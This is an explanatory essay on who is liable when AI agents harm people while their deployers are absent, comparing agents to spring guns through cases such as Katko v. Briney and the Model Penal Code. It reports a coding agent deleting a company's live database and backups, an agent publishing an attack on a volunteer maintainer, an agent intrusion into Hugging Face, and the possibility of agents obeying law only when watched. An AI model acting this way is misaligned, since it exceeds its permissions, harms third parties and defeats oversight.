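# Who answers for harm done by AI agents acting while their deployers are absent

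## Spring guns, AI agents and the law of injuries

A spring gun is a firearm rigged to fire at whoever trips a wire or opens a door, with nobody present to decide whether to shoot. British landowners set them against poachers in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, and English courts had to decide whether an owner who set such a device and left must pay when it injured a stranger. American courts later faced the same question, notably in *Katko v. Briney*, a 1971 Iowa case over a shotgun wired to a bedroom door.

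AI agents again raise the question of who answers for harm done in the deployer's absence. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving a machine, without approval of each step. Its deployer is the person or organisation that sets it running for its own purposes, and its developer is the organisation that builds or trains the AI model. A developer that runs the agent itself is also the deployer, as OpenAI was in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law here is unsettled, and Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

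### How a spring gun worked

The crudest spring gun was a rifle propped on a split stick, with a trip wire to the trigger. *Rural Reflections*, a London Review of Books review of a history of trapmaking, describes both this and a purpose-built flintlock on a swivel. One such flintlock survives in Aberdeen. Its catalogue entry, *spring gun*, dates it to between about 1770 and 1827 and describes a wide bell-mouthed barrel almost entirely enclosed in an iron-banded wooden stock, about 45 centimetres long. A spike held the gun in the ground or in a wooden post. Wires ran to rings on a bar at the trigger, and a person who walked into a wire swung the muzzle towards himself and fired the gun.

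Owners stretched a spring gun's wires at right angles to one another, so one gun could guard more ground than a man trap, a steel device that closed on a leg. Spring guns were therefore more common than man traps, according to North Herts Museum's *Man traps and spring guns at Burymead*. Most protected game on enclosed estates, but some stood in churchyards to deter men who dug up fresh corpses and sold them for dissection.

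The gun fired no matter who pulled its wire. Besides poachers, the victims of guns and man traps included maidservants, clergymen, courting couples, plant collectors, boys looking for birds' nests, and members of the owner's family and his gamekeepers. In 1827 Parliament banned both devices outdoors but still allowed guns set inside a home at night. Lord Suffield, a Norfolk landowner whom many of his peers regarded as a traitor to his class, initiated the ban.

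### What an AI agent does between instruction and result

Researchers disagree on what counts as an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the language model directs its own process and tool use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 commercial products, required systems to work with little oversight, break a broad goal into smaller ones, change their surroundings directly, and cope with incomplete instructions.

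Most current agents consist of a language model connected to tools. The user states a goal, and the model produces a command, such as one to open a file or send a request to another company's server. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result, which the model uses to produce the next command. This cycle may repeat three times or several hundred, and the user need not have specified any of the commands.

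An AI agent differs from a trap most in how hard its actions are to predict. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, contrasts a vending machine, whose programmer fixed the response to each coin and button, with a spam filter that derives its own rules from examples of spam. A spring gun is like the vending machine, because its owner knew exactly what it would do, though not whom it would shoot. The deployer of an AI agent knows the goal but often cannot predict what the agent will do to reach it.

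An incident in April 2026 shows how a stranger can end up bearing the loss. PocketOS, which makes booking management software for car rental firms, was using Cursor, a coding agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported, from the founder's account, that the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found a mismatch in its login credentials. It responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway's chief executive said that the agent had used an access token with full permissions, and that its command went through an old interface that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions.

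*An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that Railway recovered the data, but that the rental firms lost access to their customer records during an outage of more than 30 hours. TechRound adds that when people arrived to collect cars, staff could not match them with a booking. Neither the firms nor the drivers had started the agent. By contrast, the journalist in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) had chosen to use the shopping agent that spent $31.43 on eggs without his permission.

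### Three kinds of absence

A deployer can be absent from a harmful act in three ways. They may be elsewhere, in another building or country. They may be nearby but not watching. Or they may be watching closely but unable to intervene in time.

A spring gun ordinarily involved all three. It saved the owner from paying a gamekeeper to stand in every wood all night, so the owner was normally somewhere else and saw nothing. A householder asleep above a gun in the hall was at home but not watching. Even an alert owner could at best shout before the intruder reached the wire, and could not stop the shot once the wire had moved.

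With an AI agent, these three kinds of absence can occur separately. Distance matters least, since a deployer on another continent can follow each step on a screen and halt the run. The owner of a spring gun could not do that even from the next field. But deployers commonly don't watch. In February 2026 an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a widely used Python library, after he rejected code it had submitted. Shambaugh described the incident on The Shamblog in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The Decoder reported that the agent's anonymous operator later came forward and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared, though his word is the only evidence for this.

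The deployer may have been watching during the PocketOS deletion but unable to stop it. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* reports that the founder was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing, though Leib and Farrant do not mention this. Even if he was looking at the screen, a single command did the damage, and nine seconds is very little time to notice a wrong command, understand it and cancel it.

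Many deployers supervise their agents only partly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents generate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that users who must approve one request after another stop reading what they approve. The usage figures in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) partly support this. New users of its coding agent let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to monitoring the agent's overall work. That kind of supervision works against slow mistakes but would have done little to help PocketOS.

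Anthropic also found that, of the 998,481 actions it sampled, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. The sample covers only Anthropic's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic's own model classified the actions.

How much a deployer sees depends partly on the agent's design. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the user's role, from most to least involved, as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats the choice of role as separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent can still stop and ask before each deletion. An agent acts unattended when no one is watching who could stop the act before it causes harm. Inattention or too little time to intervene makes an act unattended, but distance alone does not.

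### Civil and criminal liability

The same injury can lead to both a criminal case and a civil case. In a criminal case the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and seeks punishment. In a civil case the injured person sues, must show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and normally seeks money, called damages. A civil wrong of this kind, other than a breach of contract, is called a tort.

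Setting a spring gun could lead to both a prosecution and a tort claim. Section 31 of the *Offences Against The Person Act, 1861*, an English statute reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, made it a crime to set one with intent to kill or gravely injure a trespasser or anyone else who came into contact with it. The section also covered a person who knowingly left in place a gun set by someone else. It exempted vermin traps, and guns protecting a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise. A conviction did not compensate the victim, who had to bring a separate claim in tort.

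Negligence is the tort of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care where a duty of care is owed, and the person suing, the claimant or plaintiff, has to establish four things:

- **Duty.** The law required the defendant to take care for people in the claimant's position, as it requires drivers to take care for other road users.
- **Breach.** The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances.
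- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is not too remote.
- **Damage.** The claimant suffered an actual injury or loss.

Foreseeability matters to the first three. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated harm of that kind. A rental firm suing over the PocketOS deletion could have trouble establishing even a duty of care, because English and American courts are slow to find one where the only loss is financial. A claim under its contract with PocketOS might be stronger.

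Battery is the tort of intentionally causing harmful or offensive contact with another person. The contact can be indirect, as with a bullet. The claimant must prove intention, not just carelessness, but need not prove lasting injury. Wiping a database is not battery because it involves no contact with a person.

A defendant who used force may have a privilege, such as self-defence, that makes otherwise wrongful force lawful. English lawyers more often call this a defence. The defendant usually has to prove the facts that support it, and the force must be proportionate to the threat.

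Under strict liability the claimant does not have to prove intent or carelessness. Keepers of wild animals, American firms that blast with explosives and makers of defective products can be strictly liable, though the claimant must still show that the animal, explosion or defect caused the harm. Vicarious liability makes one person, typically an employer, answer for a tort that another has committed. It fits AI agents badly because it requires a wrongdoer who is capable of committing a tort. The word "agent" is misleading here, because in law an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, and software is not a person.

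Under the older common law (law made by judges in their decisions), an occupier's duty to someone injured on the land depended first on what kind of visitor the victim was. An invitee, such as a customer in a shop, came for a purpose connected with the occupier's business, and the occupier had to take reasonable care to find and deal with dangers. A licensee, such as a dinner guest, had permission to be there, and the occupier had to warn of known hidden dangers. A trespasser had no permission, and the occupier's main duty was not to injure him deliberately or recklessly. England merged invitees and licensees by statute in 1957. Some American states have since abandoned the classes in whole or in part, and others keep them.

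### Which texts bind a court

Disputes over spring guns draw on four kinds of text, which differ in legal force. A court decision binds the lower courts of the same legal system on the point of law it decided. Other courts may find it persuasive but need not follow it. An English ruling does not bind an American judge, and a ruling of Iowa's supreme court on Iowa law does not bind a court applying Texas law. A statute binds every court in its territory and overrides earlier decisions that conflict with it, though in the United States it must comply with the constitution.

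The other two come from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors. Its Restatements set out the common law in numbered sections, with comments and examples. A Restatement has no legal force of its own, but American courts cite them constantly, and a section becomes law in a state once that state's courts adopt it. The Model Penal Code, which the Institute completed in 1962, is a draft criminal code for legislatures. It applies only where a legislature has enacted it, and many states enacted parts of it with changes.

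### Why the AI system cannot be the defendant

Only a legal person can owe a duty, own property or pay damages. Humans and companies are legal persons, but AI systems are not. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on how English private law deals with AI harms. It assumes, as the law firm Freshfields reports, that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, and it concludes that existing law can generally allocate responsibility among the people and companies involved. According to the Taskforce's summary, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the statement covers only harms that nobody caused deliberately. The statement does not bind the courts, as another firm, Pinsent Masons, pointed out when the draft appeared.

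Some American legislatures have passed statutes saying that AI systems are not legal persons. Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which opposes such laws as premature. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts Tennessee as a fourth, though The Regulatory Review listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June 2026. A bill introduced in Ohio would add that an AI system cannot bear liability, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). Where no statute addresses the question, AI systems are still not legal persons, because software becomes one only if the law makes it one. Herbosch cites a 2021 proposal to give AI systems a personhood modelled on that of companies, but it has not been adopted.

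A claim over an AI agent is therefore always a claim against some human or company. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible when its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, as Haykel recounts. The PocketOS incident has more possible defendants. PocketOS deployed the agent, Cursor supplied it, Anthropic built the model, and Railway ran the interface that accepted the command. Any of them might raise an autonomy defence, the argument that a defendant is not liable because the AI caused the harm on its own. If they all succeeded, the rental firms would have nobody left to sue.

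## The rule that a device may do only what its owner could do in person

Owners of spring guns could argue that the intruder had fired the gun while they were nowhere near it, which was an early form of the autonomy defence. Judges responded by asking what the owner could lawfully have done if he had been there. Under this present-owner rule, an owner may not do through a device what he could not lawfully do in person.

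### The tulip garden

Holbrook grew expensive tulips in a walled garden he rented in Gloucestershire, nearly a mile from his house. He and his wife had sometimes slept in the garden's one-room summer-house to guard them. After a thief took flowers and roots worth at least £20, Holbrook and another man set a spring gun in the garden. Its wires ran about fifteen inches above the ground from the summer-house doorway to the tulip beds and crossed three or four of the paths, but Holbrook put up no notice.

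A neighbour's peafowl strayed into the garden, and a youth named Bird went in to fetch it. The wires were visible from the wall, but Holbrook admitted that Bird had not seen them and did not know about the gun. Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*, a study aid for law students, gives Bird's age as nineteen and describes a severe wound above the knee.

Bird sued, and in May 1828 the Court of Common Pleas decided *Bird v Holbrook* in his favour because Holbrook had not warned him. One of the judges, Burrough, also gave a broader reason. Even if Holbrook had been present, he could not have taken Bird into custody, because Bird was only a trespasser. "No man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly," Burrough said. Eight years earlier, in *Ilott v Wilkes*, another English court had accepted that the owner could not have inflicted the wound in person, but still found for the owner because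 the victim knew about the guns. Connecticut's highest court later rejected that reasoning in *Johnson v. Patterson* (1840).

### The Brineys' farmhouse

The Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971) concerned a farmhouse that had stood empty for years. Bertha Briney inherited it in 1957, and over the next ten years intruders broke windows and stole household items. She and her husband Edward boarded up the doors and windows and posted "no trespass" signs, the nearest 35 feet from the house. On 11 June 1967, three days after another break-in, they tied Edward's 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed and wired its trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward first aimed it to hit an intruder in the stomach, then lowered the barrel to leg height at Bertha's suggestion. Nobody could see the gun from outside, and the Brineys posted no warning of it. Edward later testified that he had been "mad and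 tired of being tormented" but had not intended to injure anyone.

Marvin Katko, who worked at a petrol station seven miles away, had seen the house while hunting and thought it was abandoned. He and a friend had taken some old bottles and fruit jars from the property, and on the evening of 16 July they came back for more and got in through a porch window. When Katko started to open the bedroom door, the gun blew away much of his right leg above the ankle, including part of the shinbone. He spent 40 days in hospital, then about a year in a cast and another in a brace. The leg remained shortened and deformed.

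Katko pleaded guilty to a minor theft and paid a $50 fine. He then sued the Brineys. His medical bills and lost earnings came to less than $3,600, but the jury of local residents could also compensate him for pain and future disability. It awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others.

The trial judge had told the jury that owners may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force that will kill or cause great bodily injury, even against a trespasser who is breaking the law. A spring gun was justified only against someone committing a violent felony or a felony punishable by death, or endangering human life. Breaking and entering was not a violent felony.

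The state supreme court approved those instructions and upheld the judgment. It relied partly on its own 1873 decision in favour of a man shot while stealing grapes from a vineyard. It also quoted the US Supreme Court, which had described the injury from a spring gun as "no more justified than if he had held the gun and fired it". The state court did not decide whether the law permits punitive damages in such a case, because the Brineys had not raised the point at trial. One justice dissented, chiefly over whether the Brineys had intended to shoot anyone.

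### Why life and limb outweigh property

The Iowa court also quoted section 85 of the Restatement of Torts, which MacN (1995) reproduced in a post to an internet mailing list. Under that section, an owner who protects land or goods with a device likely to kill or seriously injure escapes liability only if the intrusion was "in fact, such that the actor, were he present, would be privileged" to stop it by intentionally inflicting that harm.

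The words "in fact" make this rule stricter than the one for an owner who is at home. Bohlen and Burns (1926) explained in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* that an owner facing an intruder may use deadly force if he reasonably believes the intruder will kill or seriously hurt someone, and if nothing else will stop the intruder. A reasonable mistake can therefore excuse an owner who is present, but not the owner of a spring gun, who is not there to form any belief about the person who sets it off.

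The section rests on a judgement that human life and limb matter more than an owner's interest in keeping people out. According to the passage that the Iowa court quoted, the difference is so great that an owner may not use deadly force unless the intruder threatens death or serious injury to people on the premises. Bohlen and Burns defended this partly by arguing that society needs its citizens "both as fighting men and workers", which now sounds odd. They wrote that this interest differs in kind from society's interest in keeping property safe.

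The argument for the rule has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person standing guard may not kill or seriously injure someone merely to protect property.
2. Someone who sets a device to use force on whoever comes is using that force, even though it acts later and elsewhere.
3. Absence gives an owner no permission that he would lack if he were present.
4. An owner therefore may not set a device to kill or seriously injure someone merely to protect property.

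Some courts were unwilling to rule out killing to protect property. In *Gray v. Combs* (1832), a Kentucky court rejected Blackstone's view that people may kill to prevent a crime only if the law punishes that crime with death. Connecticut's highest court went further in *State v. Moore* (1863). An owner could already kill a night-time thief to protect a hen roost close to his house, because the law treated breaking into it as burglary, and the judges thought it absurd to deny the same protection to a bank or a shop full of jewellery. The inconsistency was real, but it could equally be a reason to forbid killing to protect a hen roost. An Alabama court made the case for forbidding it in 1877, in a passage that the Supreme Court of Virginia quoted in *Pierce v. Commonwealth* (1923). The Alabama judges reasoned that money can make good a trespass, and that an owner who wants more protection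 should build stronger fences and keep a closer watch.

Owners could also argue that the intruder shot himself by touching the wire. The Connecticut judges answered that an injury the owner would not be justified in inflicting directly does not become justified because the wrongdoer helped cause it. This is persuasive for someone like Katko, who opened a door without knowing what was behind it, but less obviously right for someone who knew about the gun.

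An owner's absence makes deadly force more dangerous without making it any more necessary to save life. Bohlen and Burns pointed out that a device cannot tell a lawful visitor from a thief, choose how much force to use, or give the warning that an owner must often give before using any. This answers the most practical objection to the rule, which is that absent owners need stronger protection, though they accepted that the owner of a large estate cannot patrol all of it, in person or through employees.

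Bohlen and Burns allowed one exception to the rule, for barbed wire or broken glass on a wall, which may hurt a harmless trespasser slightly more than the owner was allowed to in person. They found no English or American case that held an owner liable to a trespasser for such an injury. They thought this right, because the injury is small and owners need fences that work. The rule is therefore strict only about death and serious injury.

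### A ceiling or an equivalence

Courts and writers have stated the present-owner rule in two ways. Under the first, a device may never do more than its owner could do in person. The second keeps that limit but also allows the device to do whatever the owner could. The difference matters only when the owner could lawfully have fired in person.

*State v. Moore* states the equivalence most clearly. A blacksmith in Colebrook, Connecticut, had set three loaded guns in his shop to guard against burglars. Prosecutors charged him with creating a public nuisance because at least one gun pointed towards the road. The judges held that a man may not do indirectly what he may not do directly. They also applied the converse. State law treated breaking into such a shop at night to steal as burglary, and an owner could kill to prevent a burglary, so the blacksmith would have been justified if his guns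 had killed a burglar. He won for a different reason: nobody had shown that the shot could reach the road with enough force to hurt anyone.

Section 85 also equates what a device may do with what its owner could do in person, limited by the words "in fact". California's supreme court later refused to apply this rule to criminal charges in *People v. Ceballos* (1974).

Suppose an armed man breaks into an occupied house to kill the family, and a spring gun in the hall shoots him. If nothing less would have stopped him, the householder could have shot him in person, so under the equivalence the gun's shot is privileged too. The ceiling leaves open whether the shot is privileged.

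If the same man enters the Brineys' empty farmhouse, it becomes unclear what "were he present" means. A court that imagines Edward Briney in the bedroom will find that the gunman threatens his life and that Briney may shoot. But the threat exists only because the court has put him there. The Supreme Court of Washington avoided this mistake in *State v. Barr* (1895), a case about a gun left in a boarded-up cabin. It reasoned that a burglar could have endangered nobody inside, so the owner could not use deadly means to keep burglars out. Under the better test, a court keeps the facts as they were, including the empty building, and asks what force anyone could lawfully have used against the actual threat.

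For a petty thief like Katko, the two readings usually agree, because an owner may not shoot someone over a few fruit jars. But the rule's effect depends on how freely local law lets an owner who is present kill. In Connecticut in 1863, it would have protected the owner of a spring gun that killed a man who came to steal a blacksmith's tools. It did not protect the Brineys in Iowa, where the trial judge did not count breaking and entering as a violent felony.

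The victim in *Pierce v. Commonwealth* was a policeman. Irvine Pierce kept a small store and shoe-repair shop in Danville, Virginia. After several burglaries he set a gun inside the street door to fire at the body of anyone who opened it. He knew that policemen patrolled the street every night and tried that door to check that it was locked. At about three o'clock one morning an officer named Jones pushed the door with his foot. It flew open, the gun fired, and Jones died within minutes. Pierce had not told the police about the gun, though he testified that he had nailed a wooden button to the inside of the door to remind himself of the danger.

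A present owner had no right to shoot an officer who was checking a lock, so Pierce fails on either reading. A looser rule that allowed for reasonable mistakes might have helped him. A shopkeeper who hears his door fly open at three in the morning could reasonably take the visitor for a violent burglar, and may have a defence if he fires in that belief. Section 85 would have ruled out that argument because Jones was not in fact a burglar, but it came later and covers only tort claims. The jury convicted Pierce of second-degree murder. The Supreme Court of Virginia held that the evidence could support that verdict, largely because he had never warned the police, but it ordered a new trial because the jury had inspected the shop without him.

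The rule that a device may do no more than its owner could do in person has firmer support than the rule that it may do as much. Holbrook, the Brineys and Pierce had all gone beyond what an owner could do in person, so none of those courts had to decide whether a device may do everything its owner could. The Connecticut judges acknowledged that they did not have to decide this either, because the blacksmith's guns had hit nobody.

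### The rule removes a defence

The present-owner rule prevents an owner from justifying an injury as protection of his property, but the victim still has to prove that the owner committed a tort. In *State v. Moore* the judges held that setting spring guns on one's own premises was not unlawful in itself, although the owner might have to answer for any injury they caused. Katko would have had no injury to sue over if he had left the house before reaching the bedroom.

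The trial judge in Iowa told the jury that Katko had to prove four things: that the Brineys had set the trap in a vacant house to protect household goods, that its force exceeded what people may reasonably use to protect property, that he had been injured, and that the trap had directly caused his injury. Requiring Katko to prove excessive force favored the Brineys, since the defendant usually bears the burden on that point. They did not object to the instruction.

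The rule does not by itself make an owner liable. If a faulty electric gate crushes a visitor, its owner had no right to crush the visitor by hand, but that does not show that the owner meant harm or was careless. Unless some form of strict liability applies, the visitor still needs evidence of one or the other, such as a fault that the owner knew about and left unrepaired.

### What a deployer gains by delegating

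Applied to AI agents, the rule means that a deployer gains no permission by delegating. If the law forbids a person to read a rival's private messages, that person cannot justify doing so by having an AI agent read them. Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, considered what *Katko* implied for security robots, but the rule can also apply to machines that cannot use physical force.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argued for a similar principle, that people should not owe a lower duty of care when they use an AI agent in place of a human one. Their principle concerns how careful a deployer must be, while the present-owner rule concerns what a deployer may justify. The law of agency, which governs human agents, has a closer match. An agent's authority does not extend to acts that the person giving the instructions could not lawfully do.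 This limit exists because nobody can hand over a permission they do not have, and that reason also applies to software.

Suppose a thief steals an engineering firm's design files, and the firm tells its AI agent to get them back. The agent traces the files to a server, guesses the password, copies the files and deletes the server's copies. The firm owns the designs, as the Brineys owned their bottles, but computer-crime laws in the United States and Britain generally forbid people to enter someone else's computer without authority, and they contain no general exception for owners looking for stolen data. If the firm's own engineers could not lawfully break into the server, the firm cannot justify the break-in by sending an agent instead.

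If the thief had instead moved the files to another folder in the firm's own cloud account, an employee could move them back, so under the equivalence the agent could too. The agent could also be wrong about whose server it is. Thieves often store stolen data on computers they have taken over, so the machine might belong to a hospital that knows nothing about the theft. The hospital would then be in the position of the policeman at Pierce's door. Even if the law let owners break into a thief's computer, a condition like the one in section 85 would make the firm answer for the agent's mistake.

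To win a claim against the firm, the server's owner would still have to show a wrong and a loss. The firm might answer that it never told the agent to break into anything. The Brineys could not say that, because they had chosen the gun, the door and the height of the barrel, whereas many deployers choose only a goal. The present-owner rule settles whether the break-in would have been lawful if a person had done it, but not whether a deployer who did not choose the break-in must pay for it.

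The rule has to be applied more carefully to AI agents than it was to guns. Anyone may email a company to complain. An agent that sends a million complaints in an afternoon repeats an act its deployer could lawfully do once, but it may disable the company's mail system. A comparison with an owner acting in person has to include the scale and speed of what the agent did. Otherwise the rule will permit harm that no person could have caused by hand.

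### Agents designed to follow the law

The present-owner rule applies after someone has been injured. To act earlier, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that in high-stakes settings, the law should require developers and deployers to make sure AI agents will refuse to break the law, even when the people they work for tell them to. The paper contrasts such agents with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its deployer more harm than good.

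In the case of the stolen files, a henchman might conclude that nobody would trace a break-in, and enter the server. A law-following agent would refuse to enter it and might draft a report to the police or ask the hosting company to preserve the files.

A spring gun could never have met this requirement, for the reasons Bohlen and Burns gave in objecting to mechanical devices. O'Keefe and colleagues think that AI agents can, because language models can read laws and apply them to facts. They wrote that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its own blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. In the tests they cited, GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, but language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. Those models are now several generations old, and ignorance of the law is a smaller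 obstacle than it was. It is harder to make sure that an agent obeys the laws it knows.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights, without making them legal persons. To decide whether an agent had broken the law, they would first ask whether a human who did the same thing would probably have broken it. This test is close to the rule that a device may do only what its owner could do in person, but it uses an imagined human in place of the absent owner.

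Many offences also require a state of mind, such as knowledge or intent. They suggest that courts could infer one from the agent's instructions, behaviour and written reasoning, although they accept that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Legislatures could instead write versions of these offences that apply to AI agents and require no state of mind. Ayres and Balkin also favour objective standards, but they treat AI programs as technology and place responsibility on the people who use it.

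Making an agent follow the law would not release its deployer from liability. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that their proposal should change existing liability rules for harm from AI agents. Their case is strongest for government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, so the threat of damages deters little. In high-stakes uses like these, they would require deployers to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, also called for this check before governments entrust agents with power.

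They leave much unsettled, including which laws an agent should follow, how much legal risk it may take, and whether the requirement should cover ordinary private uses such as the engineering firm's. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) examined the proposal's legal basis and technical limits, and looked to Spanish law for a precedent for duties without full personhood. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) summarised the discussions in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* without trying to record a consensus.

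A harder problem is checking that an agent will obey the law when nobody is watching. An agent that obeys only to avoid detection may behave perfectly in every test and break the law once it runs unattended. Written rules do not solve this. By February 2025, OpenAI's published specification required its models to comply with applicable laws, but its agents still intruded into Hugging Face in July 2026.

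## Whether a machine that can judge may use force

If a device may do whatever its owner could do in person, a householder who could lawfully shoot a murderer may set up a gun to do it for him. The main objection is that the gun would also shoot a child. *Spring Guns*, a section of a criminal-law treatise, lists other possible victims, including a drunk neighbour at the wrong door, a police officer and a firefighter. It also gives an argument for the guns, that they may protect an old or infirm householder especially well.

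The objection to deadly devices is about what a trip wire cannot detect. Cameras and trained software can detect some of it, so whether a machine equipped with them may use force depends partly on whether courts and legislatures had other reasons for condemning such devices.

### The pistol in the garage

The objection persuaded the Supreme Court of California in *People v. Ceballos* (1974). Don Ceballos lived alone above his garage, where he sometimes slept and kept about $2,500 worth of property. Someone stole tools from his home in March 1970, and on 12 May he found the garage lock bent and one door marked by prying. The next day he mounted a loaded .22 pistol inside, aimed it at the centre of the doors and wired it to fire if one of them opened several inches.

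Two boys, aged 16 and 15, had damaged the lock. Neither boy had a gun or knife when they came back on the afternoon of 15 May, while Ceballos was out. They looked through the windows and saw nobody, and Stephen, the older boy, removed the lock with a crowbar. As he pulled the door open, the pistol shot him in the face. He testified that he had come for musical equipment to sell because he owed a friend money, but that he might not have gone through with it. Ceballos told the police that "he didn't have much and he wanted to protect what he did have".

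A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and the trial court put him on probation. On appeal he argued that the law would have let him shoot a burglar in person, so it should let him do it with a wired pistol. All seven judges rejected this. They reasoned that someone who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, while deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion" and endanger children, firefighters and police officers.

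The judges also thought it unworkable for criminal law to excuse a spring gun whenever its owner could lawfully have fired it himself. Criminal law has to tell people in advance what they may do, and an owner who sets a gun does not know whether a murderer or a child will open the door, so luck would decide whether he had committed a crime. The judges therefore rejected this excuse in criminal cases, but did not decide whether tort law should allow it.

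Ceballos would have lost even under the rule he relied on. California's definition of burglary covered anyone who entered a shop meaning to steal, and the judges thought it would be absurd to let a store detective kill such a person. They allowed deadly force only against a burglary that threatened, or was reasonably believed to threaten, death or serious injury. This burglary did not meet that test, because nobody but the two boys had been on the premises.

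The argument from luck is weaker against a machine that can judge whom it may shoot. Its owner still does not know who will come, but he may know from testing how often it fires at the wrong person, and a legislature could limit that error rate. The bigger difficulty is that the garage was empty. A machine that applied the law perfectly would have held its fire there, because the two boys were unarmed and there was nobody to protect. It would do the same with almost any other intruder, so a gun in an empty building has almost no lawful use, however well the machine judges. The case for armed machines therefore has to be about occupied buildings.

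Even in an occupied building, a machine with a low error rate can kill many people, because harmless visitors greatly outnumber attackers. Suppose 1,000 harmless people come through a guarded door for every armed attacker, and the machine mistakenly shoots 1% of them. It will shoot ten harmless people for each attacker it meets. To reduce that to one, it would need an error rate of 0.1%.

### What the Model Penal Code lets a device do

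Section 3.06(5) of the Model Penal Code allows an owner to protect property with a device only if three conditions are met.

The device must not be "designed to cause or known to create a substantial risk" of death or serious bodily injury. A spring gun fails this condition, and so does a turret that fires live rounds, even if it never shoots the wrong person, because the condition concerns how badly the device hurts people. A fence that gives a brief, harmless shock would pass.

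Using that particular device against entry or trespass must also be reasonable in the circumstances as the owner believes them to be. A sprinkler that soaks intruders is easier to defend than a robot that sprays them with an irritant. A machine's ability to tell people apart does help here, because a robot that never sprays children is easier to defend than one that sprays everybody.

Finally, the owner must take reasonable care to let probable intruders know about the device, unless it is one people customarily use for the purpose, such as barbed wire. A robot with pepper spray is not customary, so its owner would have to give notice.

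For deadly force, the Code rejects the equivalence between a device and an owner who is present, and holds the device to a stricter limit. An owner who is present may use deadly force against a burglar who has threatened deadly force in front of him, or whom he could not stop by milder means without putting himself or someone with him in substantial danger. A device protecting the same property may never use deadly force.

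Tennessee has enacted the three conditions in nearly the same words (*Tenn. Code Ann. § 39-11-616*). Hawaii permits, within strict limits, some devices that may cause discomfort or injury, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-306*.

Section 3.06(5) covers only the protection of property. If a machine defended people, a court would have to turn to the Code's rules on self-defence and the defence of others, which do not mention devices.

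### Four abilities of a person on guard

A human guard can identify who has come in, judge whether they threaten anyone, warn them before using force, and stop when the threat ends. A machine or an animal may have only some of these abilities.

| | Identifies the intruder | Judges the threat | Warns first | Stops when the threat ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring gun | No | No | No, unless the owner posts a notice | No |
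| Guard dog | Knows its household, but not a firefighter from a burglar | Crudely, from movement and noise | Usually barks or growls | Unreliably, without a handler |
| Camera-guided turret | Depends on its software | May detect a weapon, but not what its holder intends | Yes, with a speaker and a programmed delay | Can cease fire, but cannot recall a shot |
| AI security robot | Partly, from faces, badges and number plates | Partly, and it can question people or call a human | Yes | Yes, if it uses only mild force |

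A gun can aim accurately without identifying its target. The Next Web, a technology news site, described a sentry gun that a Syrian man built in 2018, with a rifle mount, a trigger-pulling mechanism and a base that turned full circle to follow heat signatures. A firefighter gives off heat just as a burglar does. Such a gun would hit a child more reliably than Ceballos's pistol, but it would be no better at recognising that the target was a child.

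Better software could recognise a firefighter's helmet or a resident's face, but neither shows whether the person is dangerous, since a burglar can wear a uniform and the resident may be the one attacking the family. To judge a threat, a guard has to work out what someone is about to do, often from context, because a man holding a knife in a kitchen, for example, may be making supper.

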